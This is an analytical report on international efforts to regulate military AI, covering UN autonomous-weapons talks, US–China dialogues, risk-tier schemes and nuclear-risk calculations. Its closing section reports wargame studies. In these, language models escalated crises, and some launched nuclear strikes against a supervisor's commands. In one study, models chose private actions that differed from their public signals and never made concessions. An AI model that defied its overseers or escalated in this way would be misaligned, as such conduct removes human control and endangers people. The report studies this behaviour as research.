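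In September 2026, nearly 130 countries in the talks under the Convention agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In November, about 100 countries supported regulating weapons that have little or no human oversight, but Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia as opponents. The conference promised only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

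CNA reported that advocacy groups blamed Russia more than any other country, although Russia had said in 2023 that it wanted to protect these talks. The episode also matters for risk tiers because states found it much easier to define a class of weapons than to agree on what should happen to those weapons.

### Why China and the United States stayed out at A Coruña

The A Coruña summit of February 2026 took place outside the UN and its declaration was not binding, so it was a fair test of whether the United States objected only to the UN as a venue. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed the declaration, including France and the United Kingdom.

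The 20 principles were more detailed than those of earlier summits but not very demanding. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) lists human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. States would also share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", so a government could withhold almost anything it considered sensitive.

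About 60 states had backed the Seoul Blueprint, so support fell by more than 40 per cent. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates said tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign any joint text. Both explanations are plausible, and the numbers alone are not enough to choose between them. If Afina is right, a tiered code would face the same problem, because it would have to be even more concrete.

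Li Chijiang, a senior arms-control official, set out China's position at the summit. He said that countries should give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage", keep relevant weapons under human control, and support the UN's role in making rules. He said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces but would not join an arms race. He also called for "tiered and categorized management" to balance security controls against technological development. He therefore accepted the idea of tiers in principle, but did not say what the tiers would be or what duties would come with them.

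China had already raised a concern about military advantage in a 2021 position paper, saying that countries should never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also proposed that each state create a way to hold people accountable for how its forces use the technology.

In the remarks relayed by Geopolitechs, Li did not explain why China declined to sign. Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper *Beijing Daily*, attributed the decision partly to the vagueness of "responsible use" and the declaration's failure to offset the advantages of countries that had moved early. He added that China was still catching up in military AI and wanted room to develop it, and that some provisions could contain ideological bias and lock in Western dominance. Chinese officials probably find this account acceptable, since Jin writes for a party newspaper, but it is not a government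 statement.

Jin argued that the United States refused because it wanted to protect its lead and its freedom to deploy new systems quickly, which agrees with what American officials had said at the UN. He also argued that Washington preferred to write rules within its own alliances. This is less convincing, because several close American allies, including Britain and France, endorsed the A Coruña text and Washington still turned it down.

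### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States negotiated directly with China while refusing multilateral texts. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

The White House and China's foreign ministry described the September meeting differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would meet again by November, and a channel for reporting "SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also said the two countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, in place of "artificial intelligence". *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and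 benefits.

Because the names differ, an American official might take "SI incidents" to mean failures of the most advanced commercial models, while a Chinese official might expect to hear about any serious AI failure. If an ordinary target-recognition program caused an accident at sea, the two sides could disagree about whether the channel covered it.

A separate military track began a few weeks later, when defence officials from the United States and China held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China's foreign ministry had said on 26 September that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum on the subject. The officials discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, but the Pentagon gave no details of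 any specific agreement and did not present the meeting as being about AI.

Earlier military contacts between the United States and China were of limited value in a crisis because they depended heavily on political relations. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they made little use of it afterwards.

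On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent told an audience in New York that the AI talks with China should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) also quotes his warning that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention the work on testing or human judgement.

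Neither government had published a threshold for a reportable incident by 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen meeting began. EconoTimes found that they also had not said who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that would not reveal sensitive details, though he thought distrust could slow even those.

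The two tracks may also leave a gap between them. If a commercial model broke into a foreign network, officials would have an obvious reason to use the AI channel. If two warships collided, they would use the military one. But if an AI program in an early-warning centre briefly and falsely reported a missile attack, and the other side noticed forces going on alert, that would be both an AI incident and a military crisis. No public document assigns such a case to either channel, although it is where a quick explanation would matter most.

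According to Bessent, Trump and Xi reached an agreement on human involvement in military decisions at Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. His account of the agreement did not include a threshold for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

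## How do risk-tier frameworks sort military AI?

At A Coruña, China's Li Chijiang called for "tiered and categorized management" of military AI without specifying any tiers. Drafters of a working scheme would have to decide what to classify, which property determines the tier, who assigns it, what duties each tier carries, and what would move a use from one tier to another. Existing schemes differ so much on these points that a program that detects missile launches could be prohibited under one, permitted with testing under another, and outside the scope of a third.

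### The parts of a tier scheme

A scheme can classify a whole system, a single function or a particular use. Classifying whole systems ignores the fact that the same software can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Classifying by use avoids this problem, but every new deployment needs its own decision, and a foreign government that knows a system exists still does not know its tier. Classifying by function is a compromise. For example, a drone may steer itself while a person picks its targets. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, distinguishes autonomy in selecting targets from autonomy in manoeuvring.

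Risk-tier frameworks sort military AI systems by one or more variables, including possible harm, degree of autonomy, the context in which a system operates, and whether anyone can reverse its effects. These variables can suggest different tiers for the same system. A payroll program that wrongly stops a soldier's salary may run without supervision, but a clerk can repay the money. A program that recommends which building to bomb cannot act on its own, but nobody can undo the strike if an officer follows bad advice. A framework that uses several variables needs a rule for combining them, or two conscientious officials will assign the same system to different tiers. Even when everyone agrees on the variables, it is hard to estimate how likely and how severe a failure would be.

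In most schemes, the government that owns a system also assigns its tier. That government has the best information about the system but also an interest in choosing a low tier. Drafters can limit its discretion by setting the tier for particular uses in the text, such as software that launches nuclear weapons, but the list goes out of date as the technology changes. An international panel might be more impartial, but it would need access to secret systems, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to grant.

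Depending on its tier, a system may be banned, need approval from a minister or a general, or need only the ordinary testing that any new equipment has to pass.

A tier that was right when the armed forces bought a system may be wrong a year later, because the software, the setting or the people around it have changed. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) adopts a model from the engineering association IEEE that divides the life of a military AI system into nine stages, from before development to review and retirement, and continues risk assessment through all of them. A tier scheme that followed this model would classify the same system several times, and rivals would have trouble noticing when its tier changed.

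### A five-tier hierarchy

In 2024, Jack Shanahan, the retired American general who took part in the Track II talks on a voluntary code, proposed a five-tier risk hierarchy on the law blog Opinio Juris. R.S. Panwar, a retired Indian general, created the original model. Participants from several countries refined it in Track II dialogues, and some of them presented it at the first REAIM summit in 2023. In *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, Shanahan wrote that he could find no formal risk-management structure for military AI in the United States or internationally.

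He started from the four levels of risk in the EU's AI Act: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. He thought armed forces needed different principles because their systems have to work in combat and comply with the law of armed conflict.

The hierarchy first separates weapons from decision-support systems. Weapons that pose excessive risk go into Level 1. All other weapons are permitted and go into Level 2 if their risk is high or Level 3 if it is medium. Decision-support systems go into Level 4 if they connect directly to warfighting, such as a generative model that plans attacks. Level 5 is for systems like personnel and finance software.

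States would not use Level 1 weapons, and might not develop them either, for a set period or permanently. Shanahan's main example is AI that replaces human judgement in decisions to authorise or execute a nuclear launch. He suggests Level 1 could also include lethal autonomous weapons that keep learning in the field and allow no human intervention. He said he knew of no Level 1 system in use or under development. The other four levels all require testing, and Level 2 weapons need stricter measures to reduce risk than Level 3 weapons.

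To place a weapon in one of the top three levels, officials would consider whether it is lethal, whether it is nuclear, how autonomous it is, whether its purpose is mainly offensive or defensive, whether its effects are reversible, and whether it is self-contained, depends on a network or belongs to a swarm. Shanahan gives no weights for these factors. He also wants officials to consider urgency and "operational imperatives", which could let a government move a weapon to a lower level in wartime, when rivals would most want the classification to hold.

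Purely defensive autonomous systems would normally be in Level 3, but rivals often disagree about which systems are defensive. The United States could describe an AI-enabled missile shield as defensive, while Chinese analysts fear it would weaken China's ability to retaliate.

The test for Level 1 is also partly circular, because a weapon belongs there if the overwhelming majority of states and militaries believe nobody should use it. This works well as a record of what states already agree on, but it gives negotiators no way to settle a disagreement about a new weapon.

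### Building a tier from separate risks

Blanchard and colleagues start from the circumstances in which an autonomous weapon would operate. They adapt a method that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses to assess climate risks, and break each risk into four parts.

For an armed drone that searches for vehicles near a town, the *hazard* is whatever could cause harm, such as a faulty target-recognition model or a large explosive payload. *Exposure* covers what is within reach, including residents, nearby troops, bridges and power plants. *Vulnerability* is how badly they would suffer, which could depend on whether residents can leave. The *response* consists of safeguards, such as remote shutdown, a limit on how long the drone can operate, or an outside audit. These factors can also trigger one another, as when one malfunction leads to several unintended attacks.

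The method then compares the risk with the amount a community is willing to accept. This comparison sets a threshold for prohibiting a weapon, accepting it under conditions, or accepting it more broadly. The same drone could be acceptable over open water and prohibited near the town.

Sorting systems by their safeguards and how they are used is more accurate than sorting by type of equipment, and it rewards governments for adding safeguards. But the tier then depends on details that change with every mission, and foreign observers could rarely confirm that a shutdown command or time limit worked as claimed. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of governments and other interested groups to decide how much risk is tolerable, though they acknowledge that it is hard to define a global community that could make this decision. That problem may be insurmountable for nuclear-armed rivals, since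 each would bear different risks from the same weapon.

### The American framework and its repeal

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which accompanied the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum, made risk tiers official policy. It sorted uses of AI into prohibited uses, "high-impact" uses and all others, based on their risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, human and civil rights, privacy and safety, and their effects on federal employees.

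According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, the framework set minimum standards for risk assessment and required agencies to monitor high-impact systems. The legal research service DataGuidance noted that it covered both existing and new AI systems, including those the government bought. One prohibition barred agencies from removing the human from the loop in actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This put the allied pledge of 2022 into the government's internal rules.

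The framework also made the Political Declaration's measures compulsory for American agencies in military uses of AI.

That arrangement lasted less than two years. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs agencies to adopt AI faster. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it rescinds and replaces the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework was part of that guidance, so it has almost certainly lapsed. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* describes the new memorandum more narrowly, as revoking "certain restrictions".

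The new policy still prohibits some uses of AI, including censorship and unlawful surveillance, and calls for systems to be reliable and controllable. Edwards's summary does not mention a high-impact tier. The nuclear pledge did not depend on the framework, and the Trump administration had repeated it in October 2025. But the framework does poorly on durability, the third test of anchoring, because a Chinese or Russian planner who had used the American tiers as a guide to American conduct would have lost that guide after 19 months, without any negotiation.

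### The two-tier approach in the UN talks

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) have moved towards what diplomats call a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the others. The approach is easiest to see in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which conducts the talks. The draft records the wording on which the group had provisionally agreed by December 2025.

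The draft's upper tier prohibits using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as that law requires.

States could use other autonomous weapons with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft suggests that commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They would be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it would have a mechanism to disable or destroy itself. The weapon could not make significant changes to its own mission without human intervention. States would also review modifications that significantly affected how it identified, selected or attacked targets, and this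 requirement is the beginning of a rule for moving weapons between tiers.

The draft sorts weapons by legality, so its upper tier mostly contains weapons that states already may not use. An earlier report by the group, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, had concluded that states must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. The draft adds a more useful test of whether people can anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, which engineers can investigate before anyone uses the weapon in war.

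The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A drone that accurately attacked enemy soldiers without an operator's intervention could be legal under the GGE draft, subject to controls, but the ICRC would want it prohibited. Two-tier schemes can therefore differ on some of the weapons that armed forces most want.

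#### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The final report, which the group adopted by consensus, kept some of the draft's main ideas. Among these, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and a requirement for human judgement and control. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened the report. It omits the draft's references to design, development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

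Those deletions matter for any more detailed tier scheme. Shanahan uses predictability, reliability and explainability to separate high-risk weapons from medium-risk ones. States that would not accept these words even in a non-binding text may be reluctant to let them determine which weapons face stricter duties. However, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair of the expert group said the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

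The report also defines what the two tiers apply to. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by its human operator. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". That would probably have excluded a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording could cover sensors and analytical software that only sometimes contribute to an attack. In a large network, the components that make up the "weapon" may change from one attack to the next, so officials could not always know in advance what to classify.

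#### What the Review Conference decided

When the Convention's Review Conference extended the talks in November, it left the experts to recommend whether the resulting instrument should be legally binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop", as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can regulate. The two-tier structure therefore remains, but the boundary between the tiers is still undecided.

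Progress will probably be slow. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that negotiators spent hours overnight on a few words, after Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

### Four systems in three schemes

The effects of these design choices are easier to see in examples. Imagine four systems:

- A **logistics planner** schedules deliveries of fuel and ammunition.
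- A **drone targeting aid** marks vehicles on a screen for an operator, who has to authorise each strike.
- A **cyber agent** moves through foreign networks by itself to collect intelligence, and can reach a network that carries military orders.
- An **early-warning classifier** judges whether a satellite has detected a missile launch and reports to a duty officer.

The table applies three schemes to these systems. The placements are interpretations, since none of the schemes classifies these exact systems.

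| System | Shanahan's hierarchy | US framework of 2024 | UN two-tier approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics planner | Level 5, or possibly Level 4 | Probably below high-impact | Outside |
| Drone targeting aid | Level 2 or 3 as part of a weapon; Level 4 as separate software | Probably high-impact | Outside if it cannot attack without the operator |
| Cyber agent | No clear place | Probably high-impact | Outside |
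| Early-warning classifier | Level 4 | Probably high-impact; prohibited if it replaces human involvement in a critical step | Outside, unless it works with an autonomous weapon |

The schemes come closest to agreeing on the logistics planner, though even this case is not entirely clear. Shanahan reserves Level 5 for systems that are not directly integrated into warfighting or its support. Delivering ammunition to the front surely supports warfighting, but it may not have the "direct connection" to operations that defines Level 4, so an official could defend placing the planner in Level 4 or Level 5.

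The targeting aid's tier can depend on whether a framework classifies what a system can do or how it is used. Its manufacturer might add a mode that lets the drone attack by itself if jamming cuts the link to the operator. Because the UN description refers to what a system is capable of, the drone could then count as an autonomous weapon even if its owner never switched the mode on. It would fall into the regulated tier, or the prohibited one if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects. A scheme based on use could leave the drone in its original tier until somebody activated the mode, which would not change how the drone looks from the outside.

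The cyber agent fits these frameworks least well. Shanahan's hierarchy requires officials to classify it as a weapon or a decision-support system, and spying software is not obviously either. If they classified it as a weapon, its lack of lethal force and possibly reversible effects would suggest a low risk. Neither factor accounts for the danger that the other side might discover the agent and conclude that an attack on its command network was imminent. The UN approach excludes the agent because it does not attack anyone with a weapon. Blanchard and colleagues count digital systems among the things that may suffer harm, but their definition of an autonomous weapon also requires physical force. Only the American framework had criteria broad enough to include the agent easily, since they covered risks to national security and international norms.

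The early-warning classifier's placement is the most troubling for nuclear risk. In Shanahan's hierarchy it would be a critical decision-support system (Level 4), a level below an autonomous gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. He writes that armed forces might tolerate more risk at Level 4 than from weapons that use physical force. That may be reasonable for software that helps plan an air raid, but a false warning of nuclear attack could be far more dangerous than a misfiring gun. The classifier would reach Level 1 only if it replaced human judgement in the launch decision, and its owner could argue that it doesn't because a duty officer reads every alert. The hierarchy would probably work better if officials considered the worst plausible consequence before asking whether a system was a weapon.

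The American framework handled this case better because its nuclear prohibition covered actions that inform a decision. If a commander saved time by sending the classifier's alerts to the president's advisers before anyone had assessed them, the use could move from high-impact to prohibited without any change to the software.

### Do any nuclear-armed states' tiers line up?

No two nuclear-armed states have agreed on a full set of tiers for military AI, but their existing commitments can show whether they would treat particular uses alike. The next table combines the nuclear pledges from the previous section with the UN experts' report.

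| Use of AI | United States | United Kingdom | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human control | Human control | No pledge |
| Informing that decision, such as by assessing a warning | Human control of critical actions | Human control of critical actions | Not covered by the 2024 pledge with the United States | No pledge |
| Autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
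| Other autonomous weapons | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Human control, in a form each state chooses |
| Cyber agents that can reach command networks | No shared tier | No shared tier | No shared tier | No shared tier |

The United States and Britain agree most closely, but they are allies that wrote their nuclear pledge together with France. The United States and China agree most clearly on the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have no equivalent agreement on the early-warning classifier.

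The similar entries for autonomous weapons suggest more agreement than there is. The British, Chinese and Russian delegations all welcomed the experts' report in September. In the same session, Russia said no additional restrictions or prohibitions were needed and insisted that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Turkey, which has no nuclear weapons, stated for the record that the report's elements created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

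Under that reading, each government would still classify its own weapons. One might test an autonomous drone in an empty desert, conclude that commanders could anticipate its effects, and put it in the permitted tier. A rival that expected to face the same drone in a crowded port could put it in the prohibited tier, and the agreed text would not establish which government was right.

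## Can rival states agree on how to rank the risks?

Two governments might avoid disputes like the one over the drone in the port if they ranked risks by the same method and started from the same facts. Some experts in the Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University have publicly debated such a method. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson proposed a model of how AI could cause a military crisis and three ways to rank the causes. One American and two Chinese participants then replied.

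### Sisson's model of a crisis

Sisson divides an "AI-powered military crisis" between states into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Either a technical failure or a government's decision to use AI in a dangerous or provocative way can initiate the crisis. Technical failures include errors that engineers can identify, errors they can't identify because a model is opaque or malicious, and natural distortions of a signal, like the one behind the Soviet false alarm of 1983. She sorts government uses by whether they disrupt or destroy something, and separates intentional uses from accidental or unauthorised ones.

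In the action phase, the failure or decision becomes visible to another state. It may kill civilians, wreck infrastructure or damage military forces. The injured state then responds, perhaps by limiting the damage at home or by retaliating. If it uses AI to respond, that system could also fail and make the crisis worse.

If a patrol drone fires on a coastguard ship because its software has misread the ship's outline, the ship's government sees an attack. Sisson puts a bad model, a distorted signal and an order in different categories, but the government can't tell which of them caused the drone to fire. Her categories are therefore more useful to officials planning ahead than to those who have to decide within the hour how to respond.

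### Three ways to rank the causes

Sisson thinks states need to agree on a method of setting priorities before they can decide what to govern. The most familiar method is to multiply the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects. She concedes that no widely accepted way exists to estimate the probability of any AI-powered crisis, or even of a broad category of such crises. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese respondents, agrees and says this is because there is too little data on real failures of military AI.

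Another method is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis. This gives relative weights without probabilities, but nobody can foresee every scenario. The count also depends on how finely people divide the scenarios. A drone mistaking a bus for an army lorry and a drone mistaking an ambulance for an army lorry could count as one scenario or two, so a government that wanted drones ranked higher could keep splitting scenarios to raise the count.

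States could also rank systems by technical maturity, meaning how soon they will be ready for military use. Sun considers this perhaps the most practical of the three methods because it focuses on the systems closest to deployment, but he worries that a technology dismissed as immature could suddenly come into use. Sisson similarly argues that predictions about product development need constant updating.

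She allows states to combine any of these methods with the severity of the effects on civilians, or to leave severity out, and sees no reason to trust one method more than another. But the choice would greatly affect the rankings. Target-recognition software for drones would rank high by maturity and by number of scenarios, because it is already in use and can fail in many foreseeable ways. An early-warning error could rank low by both methods even though it could start a nuclear war.

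Sun proposes that states give priority to mature applications and keep monitoring emerging ones. This is a sensible way to decide what to discuss first, but an application's maturity doesn't determine how strict its rules should be. Software that schedules fuel deliveries, for example, is mature, but hardly anyone would put it in the top risk tier.

To improve the data, he also suggests that armed forces log errors by type and impact, and regularly report cases where a system's decisions differed sharply from what its operators expected, such as when a missile-defence system failed to recognise an incoming threat. Over many years, these logs might support real estimates of probability. But rivals are unlikely to exchange complete logs, because records of missile-defence failures would reveal weaknesses.

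### A worked ranking

A ranking of risks can depend on one uncertain number. In an invented example, State A and State B consider three possible causes of a crisis. They agree on how severe each would be, on an arbitrary scale, and on the yearly probability of two of them, but not of the third.

| Cause | Severity | State A's probability | State A's score | State B's probability | State B's score |
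|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning error | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Drone misidentifies a target | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Cyber agent strikes a command network | 500 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 |

State A would deal with the cyber agent first and the early-warning error last. State B thinks an early-warning error is ten times as likely as State A does, so it would deal with that error first. A smaller disagreement would also have changed the order, since the early-warning error ranks above the drone once its probability exceeds 0.002, and above the cyber agent once it exceeds 0.005.

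Experience would not settle the argument quickly. Ten years without an early-warning error would be only slight evidence for State A's estimate, because the chance of such a decade is about 99 per cent if State A is right and still about 90 per cent if State B is right.

The ranking also depends on the severity scale. Suppose the two states scored severity from 1 to 10 and gave the early-warning error 10, the cyber agent 9 and the drone 3. Both states would then rank the drone first, with a risk score of 0.6, and no other risk score would exceed 0.1. They would still consider an early-warning error the worst outcome and a drone error the mildest. Only the distances between the severity scores would have changed, but this would affect the ranking more than the states' dispute about probability.

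Multiplying probability by severity also assumes that people are indifferent between a small chance of catastrophe and a proportionately larger chance of something milder. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study, quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis that suggests they are not. American hawks favoured whatever seemed most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves wanted to minimise the risk of nuclear catastrophe, even if that meant a less effective policy. Since these people served the same government, rival governments can hardly be expected to agree more closely on how to weigh such risks.

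### Why rivals might not want the same ranking

Xiao Qian (2025), in a reply also titled *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, traces the difficulty to the security dilemma, which John Herz proposed in 1950. States that try to make themselves safer can make others feel less safe, because no state can be sure of another's intentions. In Xiao's account, the United States justifies its export controls and its aim of "winning the AI race" on national security grounds, while China sees them as an attempt to contain its development. No international institution has the authority to settle the matter.

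Xiao doesn't say how this would affect a ranking, but it would probably give each side a reason to put its rival's strengths at the top, because stricter tiers place a heavier burden on the country that leads in the systems they cover. Chinese analysts who fear that American surveillance software could expose their nuclear forces would want it ranked high, while American officials could call it ordinary intelligence work. Neither side would have to lie, because there is so little data that a wide range of estimates is defensible, and each government can choose one that suits it.

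Even the two Chinese respondents use the term "red lines" differently. Sun means military uses of AI that states agree to prohibit. Xiao means sensitive areas in which cooperation isn't feasible, and urges both countries not to keep expanding them. Early-warning software could end up behind a red line in Sun's sense if the two countries agreed to prohibit some use of it, or in Xiao's if they agreed not to discuss it.

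Xiao still thinks a technical discussion about a hierarchy of risks would be a good place to start, since it could reduce misunderstandings even without producing a ranking. Colin Kahl, the American respondent, is also cautiously in favour. He doubts that outsiders could easily tell which platforms contain AI, but suggests the two countries draw up a joint list of failures and incidents, sorted by risk, number of scenarios and time.

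In her closing comment, Sisson accepts that her model leaves out technical detail and political context. She had found most discussion of the subject either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to act on. She wants the model to get participants to debate concepts and values instead of describing possible events, and to be useful "when the time is right". That is a reasonable defence of the model as an aid to discussion, but State A and State B could agree on every concept in it and still disagree about whether to write 0.001 or 0.01.

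### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that states first agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state would have to keep its nuclear command system, including its software and its people, below that ceiling, but could choose how to do so.

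The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators originally prescribed specific safety features for reactors, but a 1975 study began to quantify the risk of accidents. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 1,000,000 years of reactor operation. The commission explains this approach with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or an automatic device opens it.

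A shared ceiling is attractive to rivals whose nuclear forces differ, because they could all accept it without using the same technology. It also avoids a weakness of promises to keep a human in the loop, which a government can honour with a system that is still dangerous. However, a ceiling sets a limit for the whole command system and doesn't sort individual uses into tiers.

Saltini and Pan recommend estimating the total with event trees, which start from a fault and trace what could follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that software falsely reports a missile attack once every 20 years. An automatic cross-check misses 1 in 1,000 of these reports, officers miss 1 in 100 of those that get past the cross-check, and leaders launch in response to 1 in 10 of those that reach them. The yearly probability of a launch is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 20 million, which is below the ceiling.

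This calculation assumes that officers catch the errors the cross-check misses as reliably as they catch others. They may not, especially if they look at the same data. If officers missed half of those errors instead of 1 in 100, the probability would rise to 1 in 400,000, or 25 times the ceiling. The estimate depends heavily on how people behave when the machines around them are wrong, and Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these techniques handle human and organisational factors poorly.

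#### How much testing would it take?

Testing the whole system would avoid the need to assume anything about its parts, but the number of tests is enormous. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials for that chance to fall to 5 per cent:

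(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. For one in 10 million, it takes about 30 million. One failure would not prove that the system was too dangerous, but testers would then need nearly 60 per cent more trials to reach the same confidence.

The proposed ceiling is also a rate per year, so each trial would have to represent a full year of operation. If a warning centre assessed 1,000 alerts a year, its failure rate per alert would have to stay below 1 in 10 billion, and testers would need about 30 billion simulated alerts to check this. Computers can generate many alerts, but thousands of variations on the same few scenarios aren't independent trials. Testers might also have to restart the count after a substantial software update.

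Event trees greatly reduce the testing needed. Testers could show that the cross-check misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 false reports with about 3,000 trials, and that officers miss fewer than 1 in 100 with about 300. But this approach assumes that the failures are independent, which is harder to defend for nuclear command than for a reactor because a rival may be trying to deceive the software and the officers at the same time.

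Saltini and Pan concede that states may be unable to quantify these risks with confidence, or may decide that even the lowest achievable probability is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control alone is inadequate. But they expect states at a strategic disadvantage to accept more risk for faster decisions. Such states would have a reason to argue for a higher ceiling. For now, an event tree is more promising as a way for each government to find weak points in its own system than as a boundary that rivals could share.

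### What simulated crises add

Researchers have also tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in simulated crises. These experiments measure which actions the models select or recommend in a game, not how often a military system malfunctions. They are relevant to ranking risks because armed forces are exploring such models for planning and advice, and because Sun mentions scenario-based simulation as a more feasible alternative to calculating probabilities.

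*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Copies of one model played eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.13 to 0.21 per cent of the actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 per cent of those by a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

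Rivera and colleagues called their study a proof of concept, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Their scoring also illustrates the problem with severity scales. On one of the three scales they tried, a nuclear action scored 60 points and a violent conventional one 28, so three conventional attacks counted for more than a nuclear strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's commands.

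#### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. In each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. Both sides then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all.

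At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, and the game's accident rule, which occasionally replaces a move with a more escalatory one, raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

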